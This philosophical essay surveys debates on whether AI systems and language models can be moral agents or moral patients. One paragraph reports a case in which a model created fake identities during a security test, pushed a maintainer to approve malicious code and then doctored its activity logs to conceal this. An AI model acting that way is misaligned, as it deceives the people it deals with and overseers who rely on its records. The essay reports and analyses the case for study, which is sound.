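The programming analogy supports the practical conclusion better than the factual one, because having a `consult` method shows only that an object can do a particular job. A hospital might let a language model screen drug requests in place of a clerk, but that would not make it sensible to discipline the model for a mistake. Treating something as a moral agent includes asking its advice, relying on its promises, resenting its lies and punishing it. Behaviour that justifies one of these practices may not justify the others.

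### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Turing's test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). A judge questions a human and a machine about morality only, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, explain why this standard may be too low. People behave badly fairly often, so a machine could pass while being just as fallible, and most people would want better from a machine they depend on. Allen, Varner and Zinser had therefore also described a comparative test, which compares how moral the two are across a range of situations. A machine that never lied might fail the original test because its honesty gave it away, but still do well on the comparative one.

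The original test measures how closely a machine resembles a human moral agent, while the comparative version measures how good its conduct is. Even a high score on the comparative test shows only that a machine conforms to norms, not that it acts for moral reasons.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm point out that most moral philosophers have cared about the difference between being good and merely acting well. Aristotle drew this distinction, and Kant held that a right act has moral worth only if it comes from a sense of duty. They also borrow the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning and ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. A machine could reason correctly that theft is wrong without having anything to gain from stealing. To pass the test, they say, a machine would need some representation of free choice but would not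 need to be free itself.

They nevertheless favour testing, because performance is all anyone can observe when judging the conduct of people or machines. They expect critics will always be able to find a situation outside a system's intended setting in which it fails, the same worry Lemire has about substitutes. Researchers have since run versions of the test on language models, and philosophers still disagree about its value. Einar Duenger Bohn, for example, defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. After Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test in 2024, Bohn published a second defence in 2025.

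### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face. Critics were scornful, and one of them compared it to putting her smartphone in a dress and calling it Isobel. John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2019), takes the incident as his starting point. He does not claim that Sophia or any other existing robot deserves moral status, but he disagrees with the critics about how to settle the question. They assume that a performance can never be enough, whereas he thinks a sufficiently good one can be. His argument is this:

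1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to something that is widely agreed to have significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such things.
3. Therefore it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

By "moral status" he means being a moral patient. A robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a dog, for example, if it consistently behaves as dogs do in similar circumstances. The equivalence need only be rough because no two dogs, or people, behave exactly alike.

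Danaher's main reason for judging by behaviour is that people have no better evidence. Most theories base moral status on something mental, such as consciousness or having interests, and nobody can observe these directly in anyone else. He argues that consistent behaviour is sufficient evidence for moral status and that no other kind of evidence overrides it. He does not claim that pain is just wincing and crying out, and he accepts that the capacity to feel may be what ultimately gives a creature its status. He applies his argument even to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act exactly like people but feel nothing. Since nobody could ever confirm that a being was a zombie, he thinks people should treat it like any other human.

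He supports the claim that material does not matter by asking us to imagine learning that a loving spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based body. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to conclude that the spouse's interests no longer counted. The example is persuasive, though perhaps partly because twenty years of marriage provides far more evidence than anyone has about a chatbot.

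Danaher also answers the worry that a machine might be faking. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and you see him sprinting down the street the next day, you will conclude that he was pretending, and you will do so by observing more of his behaviour, without access to his pain. The same method applies to language models. Larsen found that small models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer an identical prompt, which counts against treating them like a person with settled principles. Random draws explain much of this inconsistency, however, and it need not involve any pretence.

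All of this concerns moral patients, not moral agents. Danaher's principle mentions "rights and duties", but the view he defends concerns the duties people owe to robots. To extend his argument to moral agency, one has to add that behaviour is equally good evidence of the capacities an agent needs. An infant's crying, for example, is good evidence that it can suffer but no evidence that it has those capacities.

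Mistakes about moral status and moral agency also have different consequences. People who wrongly give a robot moral status waste some care on it, while people who wrongly take it for a moral agent may blame it for an injury and fail to hold the manufacturer responsible. Someone can therefore consistently be generous about moral status when in doubt and much stricter about moral agency.

### Design and physical make-up as evidence

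A dog's yelp is evidence of pain because pain best explains it. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) argues that people actually rely on this kind of inference, and that it allows evidence other than behaviour. He imagines a robot animal that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. No real animal behaves this way, but if a robot dog with the same processing had moral status, the hybrid would too. People therefore cannot be judging only by matching behaviour to that of a known animal. They must be inferring some underlying property, such as the ability to feel pain, that explains quite different kinds of behaviour.

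Smids then compares a real dog with a convincing robot dog that screams and shrinks away when someone kicks it. The robot might react this way because it feels pain or because engineers designed it to simulate these reactions. Smids thinks the second explanation is by far the better one, since nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and feeling pain would add nothing to its outward performance. The robot also lacks the nerves and evolutionary history that dogs share with people.

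Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis, shows how the two kinds of knowledge affect the conclusion. After the animal yelps, the odds that it feels pain equal the earlier odds multiplied by the chance of a yelp if it feels pain, divided by the chance of a yelp if it does not. The figures below are invented.

| | Real dog | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that it can feel pain, before the kick | 9 to 1 | 1 to 99 |
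| Chance of a yelp if it feels pain | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a yelp if it feels nothing | 1% | 90% |
| Odds that it feels pain, after the yelp | 810 to 1 | 1 to 99 |

Before the kick, people's knowledge of nerves and evolution affects how likely they think it is to cause pain, and their knowledge of the design affects how likely they think a yelp would be without pain. Since the robot will yelp whether or not it feels pain, the yelp is no evidence of pain, however lifelike it sounds.

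The same reasoning weakens the evidence from a language model's moral talk. Developers train models on refusals that mention ethics, so such refusals are likely whether or not the model acts for moral reasons. But the comparison with the robot dog may not be entirely fair, because it is easy to build something that yelps without feeling pain, whereas anything that reliably gives the right answer to every new sum must in some sense be calculating. Smids mentions the possible reply that a machine could not behave exactly as if it were self-aware without being self-aware, although he suspects that it could. How far training undermines the evidence depends on whether acting for moral reasons is more like feeling pain or doing sums.

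Danaher replied in 2021 to Smids and two other critics, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Henry Shevlin. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, he accepts that his view can be framed as an inference to the best explanation. He also concedes that he cannot be strictly neutral about what grounds moral status, because pain behaviour is relevant only if the capacity to feel matters. He now calls himself "relatively neutral", arguing that behaviour will be evidence for whichever property grounds moral status, as long as that property is mental. He still holds that other kinds of evidence are less reliable than behaviour and so do not defeat it.

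His main argument for this is a reply to Shevlin, who proposed looking for similar cognitive capacities as well as similar behaviour. Danaher answers that the evidence for those capacities ultimately comes from behaviour too. Nobody could work out what a brain region does just by looking at slices of tissue, and researchers found out by observing how people with damage to that region behaved. He adds that some people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, lack structures that most people have and yet behave fairly normally, and it would be wrong to disregard them for that. Shevlin also worried that a crafty engineer could build a machine merely to pass the behavioural tests. Danaher agrees but replies that people can cheat every test of mental life, including lie detectors, which they can fool by controlling their breathing.

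That may be true of how people first learn what inner evidence means, but it does not follow that behaviour should always override inner evidence. People learned to trust thermometers because high readings went with things that felt hot. A thermometer can still show that a shivering patient who complains of the cold has a fever. Knowledge of brains or computer models could likewise begin with behaviour and later correct a conclusion drawn from it.

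Danaher's broad definition of behaviour also makes his disagreement with Smids less clear. It includes every observable pattern, even the functional activity of a brain, although he thinks brain activity is not especially reliable evidence. If the activity inside a language model also counts as behaviour, he and Smids may end up examining much the same evidence, but ethical behaviourism would then no longer be the simple rule that internal processes do not matter.

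### Whether questions about minds can be avoided

Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that judging by behaviour still requires us to decide what a mind is, although part of its appeal is that it seems to make this unnecessary. His method is to keep a being's behaviour the same, vary what people believe about its mind and see whether their moral judgement changes.

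In one of Köhler's examples, each adult on Earth acts as one neuron. They phone one another according to instructions that copy the workings of a human brain, and the network controls a robot that behaves much as a human would. Köhler thinks that if you had to either kill a human or shut down the network, you should obviously shut down the network, and that this seems obvious because the network does not seem to have a mind. But functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, so they would say that the network does have a mind. Anyone they convinced would find the choice agonising.

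Köhler gets the same result from teleo-functionalism, on which having a mind depends partly on evolutionary history. On this theory, the android Data from *Star Trek* has no mental states, however human he seems, and someone who accepted the theory would probably deny that he has a human's moral status. Ned Block's lookup table is an imaginary machine that reads all its responses from a finished list. Danaher can avoid trouble with this case by pointing out that nothing inside the machine works like a brain. But Köhler notes that Danaher's verdicts then match the functionalists', so Danaher's view will be only as plausible as theirs.

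The argument relies on intuitions about very strange cases, and Danaher is generally wary of such intuitions. Behaviour could also still be excellent evidence of a mind. But the argument shows that anyone who relies on behaviour needs a view about what it is evidence for. The same is true of moral agency. We can learn a lot from a language model's behaviour about whether it understands a moral rule if understanding consists in applying the rule sensibly and connecting it with other beliefs, but much less if understanding requires felt experience. So the claim that a system's material gives no independent reason to judge it differently already depends on a view about what agency requires.

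### Fitness to deploy

Companies are deploying language models before philosophers have agreed on whether such systems are moral agents. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, therefore asks instead whether a system is fit to deploy where its decisions have moral consequences. He assumes that current systems are not moral agents. His standard is whether a system reliably behaves much as a human moral agent would, and he proposes ten criteria for judging this.

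| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in line with widely accepted moral principles |
| Context sensitivity | Respond to the morally relevant details of a situation instead of applying rigid rules |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist biases in its training data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its knowledge |
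| Systemic resilience | Maintain its standards under attack, stress and unexpected inputs |
| Trustworthiness | Justify people's reliance by its record on the other criteria |
| Corrigibility | Change in response to correction or retraining |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions, even if much of the process stays hidden |
| Functional autonomy | Carry out complex moral tasks without constant supervision |
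| Moral imagination | Find sound answers to new dilemmas and criticise flawed norms |

Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary driverless bus and suggests ways to measure them. For example, testers could attack the system to check its resilience, or time how quickly it adapts to feedback. He admits that good measuring tools do not yet exist. Some of his methods go beyond behaviour. He would check normative integrity partly by auditing the training data, so he would use some of the evidence about design that Smids wanted to include.

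An obvious objection is that this is moral fakery. Brophy accepts a system that resembles an actor playing a virtuous person, provided it reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He also accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", in which a language model gives good reasons for a decision after the fact, even though they may not describe the process that produced it. He points out that people often decide by intuition and find their reasons afterwards.

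An explanation that doesn't give the actual cause of a decision can still help someone judge whether the decision was right, but it is a poor guide to what the system will do next. Suppose a self-driving bus brakes for a child in a yellow coat and explains that it must protect pedestrians, when it was really reacting to the colour yellow. Protecting pedestrians is a good reason to brake, but the bus may not brake for a child in grey. Even someone who cares only about safe behaviour therefore has a reason to find out what produces it.

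The criteria also show that a product fit for deployment is not necessarily an ideal moral agent. Brophy discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he was brought up to believe that this is wrong. A system with moral imagination, he says, would endorse Huck's choice even if its training texts came from a slaveholding society. But if the system's owners shared the views in those texts and tried to correct it, corrigibility would require it to give way. A bus company has good reason to want a bus that accepts correction, since it cannot be sure whose judgement will be better, but accepting correction from his neighbours would not have made Huck a better person.

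## Agency as a matter of the level of description

Köhler argued that anyone who judges a system by its behaviour must still say what that behaviour is evidence for. One reply is to deny that there is any hidden fact behind the behaviour. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features an observer tracks. They conclude that a system can be a moral agent without mental states, free will or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality".

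They call a set of tracked features a level of abstraction, or more plainly, a level of description. In the toy refusal model, for example, a user who sees only requests and replies tracks two features. A user who also notes whether the earlier conversation was reassuring tracks three, and an engineer with the file open tracks the model's three numbers as well. All three people describe the same machine correctly. On this view, nobody can say whether the machine is an agent without first stating the level.

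### Three criteria for an agent

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, reworks the argument. He begins with a minimal description of an agent as anything that produces an effect on its environment over time. Both a person and an earthquake fit this description, so he adds three criteria. A system is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, for instance through input and output. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

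Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds. A rock meets none of the criteria. A pendulum is autonomous because it swings by itself, but it does not respond to anything. A postbox is only interactive, while Alice meets all three criteria. The length of the video matters, because an observer watching for centuries would see the rock erode and would have to call it interactive.

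Adaptability is the hardest criterion to apply, since a change in behaviour may come from a new rule or from an old rule working on new data. Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains beads whose colours stand for legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. When the game ends, the operator removes each bead played if Menace lost, replaces it with two of the same colour if Menace drew, and replaces it with four if Menace won. If a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, and Menace wins after playing red, the box then holds five red and two blue, so the chance of red next time rises from 50 to 71 per cent. Menace never loses once it has played enough games.

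Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose unpredictably, so it is interactive and autonomous, but they cannot tell from one game whether it learns. Someone who watches a tournament sees its play improve and infers that its rule for choosing moves has changed, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who can see into the boxes finds that the rule stays the same. Menace always draws a bead, then adjusts the beads according to the result. The beads that change are part of the machine's state, not its rule, so Floridi concludes that at that level Menace is not adaptable and not an agent.

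He is not quite consistent about this. When he introduces adaptability, he says it may follow from the other two criteria if a system stores its rules as part of its visible state. That would seem to make Menace an agent even with its boxes open.

### Frozen models at different levels

The toy refusal model shows the same shift without any learning. If a user asks about opening a lock, then mentions working as a locksmith and asks again, the model is less likely to refuse the second time. An observer who tracks only the question and the answer will infer that the rule has changed, while one who also tracks the context sees the same formula, 3h − c − 1, applied to two inputs.

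A full-sized language model does this on a much larger scale. If a user complains about being lectured, the model may stop lecturing for the rest of the conversation. Someone who sees only the messages could reasonably say that it learned, though its weights have not changed. The transcript corresponds to Menace's beads, and the weights to the instructions for using them. The table applies the three criteria to four systems.

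| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable, if only behaviour is in view | Adaptable, if the workings are in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, in Floridi's 30-second video | No |
| One pass through a frozen model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frozen model across a long conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if earlier messages change how it answers later ones | No, if the weights are its rules |
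| Model together with its training process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes if the weights are its rules; no if the training algorithm is |

The verdicts on autonomy are debatable. A single pass ends once it produces its probabilities, but in a conversation the model keeps adding tokens after the user stops typing. Drawing those tokens at random also makes its replies unpredictable, and Floridi treats unpredictability as a sign of autonomy in Menace. A stricter reader could object that every reply is a reaction to a prompt, and that every change made during training is a reaction to an example.

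The last row shows that fixed weights matter less to this dispute than one might expect. Gradient descent follows the same rule throughout training, so an observer who treats the algorithm as the rule and the weights as state will deny that even a model in training is adaptable. Given a complete account of how neurons change, the same observer would deny that people are adaptable. Floridi warns that if a system could not be a moral agent once its behaviour was traced to its design, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that there are no moral agents. Someone who argues that a model cannot be an agent because its weights are fixed therefore has to explain why the weights, and not the transcript or the training algorithm, should be treated as the rules.

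A frozen model still differs from a person at a higher level of description. An observer who follows a thousand conversations will see the model adapt within each one and begin the next as before, unless the service stores notes for it. A person usually remembers what they learned in one conversation when they begin the next.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. He describes a human and a program that look after hospital patients. One kills a patient and the other cures one. Both respond to their patients, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments, and an observer who tracks only these things cannot tell which one is human. He concludes that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent at this level of description must count the program too.

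To judge whether such an agent is good or evil, the observer combines the tracked features into a single value and sets a tolerance. The agent is good as long as the value stays within it. For a spam filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. For the toy refusal model, it could be the percentage of harmful requests it grants, which is 12 without a reassuring context and 27 with one. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the model is good in the first case and evil in the second. If its makers raise the tolerance to 30 per cent, the model is good in both cases with the same weights. Floridi accepts that people have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement, so the calculation depends on a moral standard that people have already chosen.

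In 2004, Floridi and Sanders gave a stricter version, in which an agent is evil if even one of its actions violates the threshold. This version is rather poorly suited to systems that involve chance. If granting any harmful request is a violation, the toy model has a 92 per cent chance of counting as evil after twenty such requests, even without a reassuring context.

Floridi considers the objections that an artificial agent lacks goals, intentional states, freedom or responsibility, and thinks only the last has real force. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but denies that ethics is only about praise and blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although the dog thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus is the source of an evil that he tried to avoid. Floridi calls such agents accountable but not responsible.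 An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Instead of punishing an artificial agent, he suggests repairing it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it, much like the options that antivirus software offers for an infected file.

The distinction is useful, but its terms imply more than their definitions include. Being accountable usually means having to answer for something, which a spam filter cannot do. The account also does not require a moral agent to act for moral reasons. Nobody disputes that people can judge a system's outputs and hold its conduct to a norm. The account adds only that the system itself can be the source of the good or harm.

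### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also makes agency depend partly on the observer, but he offers a test for choosing a description. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his essay "True Believers", explains three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from its make-up and the laws of physics, as with the path of a sliding rock. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, which is how most people predict what their computers will do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

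An observer can take this stance towards anything, but it is worth taking only when it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives, or nearly as well with far less work. It is not worth taking towards the toy refusal model, because the formula gives the exact chance of a refusal. An observer who assumed that the model wanted to prevent burglaries would wrongly expect it to refuse a burglar whose request contained no harm cue. Nobody can do the arithmetic by hand for a model with 405 billion weights, so assuming that the model is trying not to help burglars may be the best available way to predict how it will answer a request in unfamiliar words.

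According to Dennett, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Even a thermostat has a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its beliefs have almost no definite content. The toy model is similar, because the same three numbers would filter email if h marked a suspicious link and c a known sender. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting is much harder to switch to a new subject matter. Dennett sees no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real belief begins.

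Dennett's view differs from pure behaviourism, which would define each belief as a tendency to behave in a certain way. Someone who believes that it is raining will usually take an umbrella, but not if she wants to get wet. Beliefs therefore predict behaviour only together with desires and an assumption of rationality. Dennett also thinks that the patterns he calls beliefs exist objectively. He imagines Martians who can correctly predict human society particle by particle, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything, and he thinks they would still miss a real pattern. He treats whether something in the brain matches that pattern as a separate empirical question. Danaher's ethical behaviourism, by contrast, treats behaviour as evidence of an underlying mental property.

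The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that the stance explains how people think about agency, but objects that they cannot tell from it how a system will behave in new conditions. People who argue that AI is dangerous typically predict that a system will do something in the world that it never did in testing. If calling it an agent means only that ascribing goals to it has predicted its behaviour so far, one can still ask why the same goals should predict what it does next. Shah thinks the answer has to come from something else, such as how the system works, experimental trends or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

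A defender can reply that a good ascription of goals must also predict new cases. This reply preserves the intentional stance as an account of what "agent" means, but finding such an ascription requires the further knowledge Shah asks for. Dennett accepts that the strategy fails under some changes, just as knowing a computer's design doesn't help predict what it will do in liquid helium. Similarly, a model that seems to want to protect people in a thousand ordinary conversations might help a poisoner who presents the request as a scene from a play.

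### Dung's dimensions of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts Dennett's test for having goals in a minimal sense. Bacteria pass because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. But Dung thinks agency involves much more than this and comes in degrees along five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

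The first dimension is goal-directedness, which is higher in systems that represent possible outcomes and compare their value than in those that merely repeat what has worked. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help, and planning is the ability to take steps now because they will be useful later. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its own reasons, then endorse or revise them. He assumes this does not require phenomenal consciousness, but admits the assumption is controversial.

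A plain chatbot scores low on several of these. Dung notes that ChatGPT acts only when prompted, so it fails his test of autonomy, though it arguably passes Floridi's in a long conversation. A language model that produces only text also lacks efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. These low scores apply to the chatbot as a product, not to its weights. Connecting the same frozen model to a web browser and an email account raises its efficacy.

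*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This behaviour suggests a good deal of planning and at least an attempt at efficacy. It is much weaker evidence of intentionality in Dung's sense, because a system can pursue a goal through many steps without being able to reflect on whether its reasons are good.

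### Lu's conditions for an AI's own ethics

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what a system would need before people could say that it had an ethics of its own and was not merely carrying out its designers'. The proposed threshold consists of three connected capacities:

1. Moral reasoning: the system can work out which principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that others have given it.
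2. Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to the principles it has worked out.
3. Moral reflection: it can examine its own principles and revise them when they conflict.

These conditions are functional, meaning they concern what the system can do, not what it is made of or whether it feels anything. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility would also require consciousness.

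Lu argues that current language models do not meet the conditions because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next token and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. Lu adds that they refuse harmful requests because of constraints others imposed, and that when training rewards them for better answers, they learn what earns points without revising a moral framework. The argument from prediction comes close to the Redescription Fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified, since a model might predict the next token partly by working out a principle. The argument from outside influence also needs a further step, because children get their first principles from other people and from praise and punishment.

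Lu supports the threshold by comparing two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited massive search and human-written rules, and few thought it understood chess. AlphaGo learned the board game Go, at first with guidance from human play, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professionals began to study moves these programs had discovered, and it became natural to say the programs had some insight into the game. Lu thinks it would be similarly reasonable to credit a system with its own ethics if it handled new cases in new ways, developed principles its makers had not supplied and taught people something about morality.

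The comparison with AlphaGo is weakest for Lu's most demanding conditions. AlphaGo's designers gave it the goal of winning, and it discovered only new ways to win, whereas a system with its own ethics would have to work out what to aim at. Go players can also check a surprising move by seeing who wins, but people have no comparable way to check whether a surprising moral principle is an insight or a mistake.

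It again matters whether one looks at the weights or the conversation. Within a conversation, a frozen model could notice that two principles it has stated conflict, give one up, and answer differently from then on, which would be something like moral reflection. Because its weights are fixed, it would start the next conversation with the same conflict.

### Whether agency becomes too cheap

If observers can choose the level of description, it seems they can turn almost anything into an agent. Floridi is willing to call a spam filter morally bad. He even says that Menace would behave unethically if it were the opponent in a computer game and kept losing after it had had time to learn, because players would overestimate their skill. Many readers will take these judgments as a sign that the definition is wrong.

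Floridi and Sanders briefly address the charge of relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004). In his later book, Floridi says that his examples are not meant to encourage relativistic doubts, because levels are "always teleological", meaning that people choose them for a purpose. He adds that the reason for adopting a level needs a justification. When the subject is moral agency, a suitable level must also count ordinary adults as moral agents, which rules out a description in terms of neurons on which nobody qualifies.

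This is a good reply for practical purposes, because the wrong level of description would give the wrong answer. A user who wants to know whether a model will remember an instruction ten messages later should look at the conversation, over which the model adapts, while an engineer who wants to know whether a correction will last until next week should look at the weights, which the correction does not change.

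The reply is less successful when the purpose is itself moral. Floridi considers the higher level appropriate for most modern software because users cannot read the code. But then a company could turn a program into an agent by hiding its code and reverse this by publishing it. Whether a developer publishes a model's weights hardly seems relevant to whether the model can do wrong. A court investigating an injury has good reason to ask for the code, whatever the user could see. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between people and computers, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility.

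Requiring that ordinary adults qualify as agents also does not determine which criteria to use, because they would still qualify if someone added a fourth, such as the ability to act for reasons. Floridi resists such additions because nobody can reliably observe another agent's intentional states, and because a simpler description also covers companies and other groups. These are good reasons when the aim is to find the source of a harm and stop it. But deciding whom to blame needs the fourth criterion, and Floridi himself requires intentional states for responsibility.

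Enactivists, who base agency on the way living things maintain themselves, reject the idea that an observer can decide where an agent begins and ends. As Fourie explains, they require that a system mark out its own boundaries, have norms that come from what it needs to survive, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude from these conditions that current language models are not agents. A bacterium marks its own boundary by maintaining a membrane, whereas with a language model an observer has to choose between the weights, the conversation and the training process. But these conditions may be too strict, because many philosophers accept that companies are agents even though the law draws their boundaries.

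## The view that moral agency requires inner experience

Enactivists deny that language models are agents because the models do not maintain themselves as living things do. A more common objection is that the models do not feel anything. On this view, a language model that consoled every mourner and turned away every burglar who asked for help would still not be a moral agent, because something that has never felt pain or comfort cannot understand what it is doing to people.

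### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. Thomas Nagel gave the usual definition in 1974, that a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. In 1995 Ned Block distinguished it from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, memory and report, whether or not the subject feels anything. When a cook burns her hand, the pain she feels is phenomenal. She needs only access consciousness to say where it hurts, remember which pan burned her and decide to use a cloth next time.

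The philosophical zombie, which Danaher would treat like any other human, has only access consciousness. Sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is usually a narrower term than phenomenal consciousness, since seeing a square is an experience but is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. Her zombies give to charity, respect rights, insult people and betray them, but they do not rejoice at saving a life or feel guilty about taking one. She grants that such creatures could do great good or harm, as a hurricane can. She denies that they could be moral agents, and she thinks the same of algorithms, which resemble zombies in the tasks they take over from people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

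1. Moral agents are autonomous and morally responsible.
2. Both autonomy and responsibility require an agent to respond to moral reasons.
3. An agent cannot respond to moral reasons unless it understands harm and benefit and cares about them.
4. Only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand and care about harm and benefit.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

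Véliz goes through eight meanings of "autonomous" collected by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, most of which are not relevant to moral agency. A tornado acts without human help but is not a moral agent, and someone who imitates everyone around her is inauthentic but can still do wrong. The relevant meaning is self-governance, which requires reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, Véliz thinks it is only following an instruction. The strain on the stranger's arms cannot be its reason for helping, in her view, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

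Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only reprogramme it, and that a killer robot cannot turn pacifist after thinking about what it does. She was writing about programs that select job candidates, play chess or find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges. Language models make this part of her argument less convincing. A model can change its answer when a user gives it a reason, such as being locked out of his own house, even though its weights stay the same. Véliz could reply that the reason still does not matter to the model, but her argument would then depend entirely on her claim about feeling.

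Véliz supports that claim by describing how people make moral choices. Someone who is about to hurt another person imagines the result, remembers what pain is like and flinches. They need not have felt the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but they need some experience of pain. Without it, Véliz says, an AI's values are only items on a list, perhaps ranked by "a number that represents weightiness". This describes the toy refusal model quite accurately, since a harm cue there counts for 3 and has no other meaning. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents form a single class, because nothing could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately without sentience.

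Véliz also points to psychopaths. Many are intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but they feel no remorse, and she agrees with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents. Psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so Véliz accepts that sentience is not enough for moral agency. She says it is still necessary because moral emotions such as guilt and compassion depend on it. The example suggests that intelligence alone is not enough either, but it is harder to tell whether what psychopaths lack is a feeling.

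Her remaining argument is practical. Like Chiang, she worries that the people behind the machine will escape blame, and she adds that locking a robot in a cell would punish nobody. This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns the effects of calling something a moral agent, which would be the same whether or not the description was true.

### Deliberation and the right reasons

Himma reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. His conditions for moral agency are free choice, deliberation and an understanding of moral rules. Understanding a rule includes recognising which facts make it relevant, for example that pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger falls under the rule against harming people.

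None of these conditions mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks they all presuppose it, including the abilities to deliberate and to understand a moral rule. His main reason is that moral agents are accountable, and it seems irrational to praise or censure something that is not conscious. He says praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

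That is a reason to think censure would be wasted on an unfeeling machine, but it does not show that the machine could not deliberate, which is a different ability. Someone can also deserve censure that would serve no purpose. A swindler who has died, for example, may still deserve reproach.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections to weapons that select their own targets. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so nobody can program it. The second is that even a weapon that chose every target correctly would not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a soldier who goes to war because he hates the enemy's race, and to a sociopath who is untroubled by killing. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, even if they kept strictly to the laws of war.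 Much better performance by the weapons could outweigh this objection.

The objection about rules applies less well to language models, because training sets their weights from examples and nobody has to write the rules down. The objection about reasons does apply to them. But the two soldiers are poor evidence that inner experience is what matters. Both have it, and they disturb people because one has the wrong concern and the other has none. The example supports a requirement of inner experience only with the added premise that a being without it can't be concerned about anything.

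### Action and response to reasons without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Jen Semler asks the reader to imagine helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and she argues that they could succeed. Floridi and Sanders also allow moral agents without minds, but they require less of a moral agent than most philosophers do. Semler keeps the usual requirements, that a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible, and examines the capacities these requirements seem to involve.

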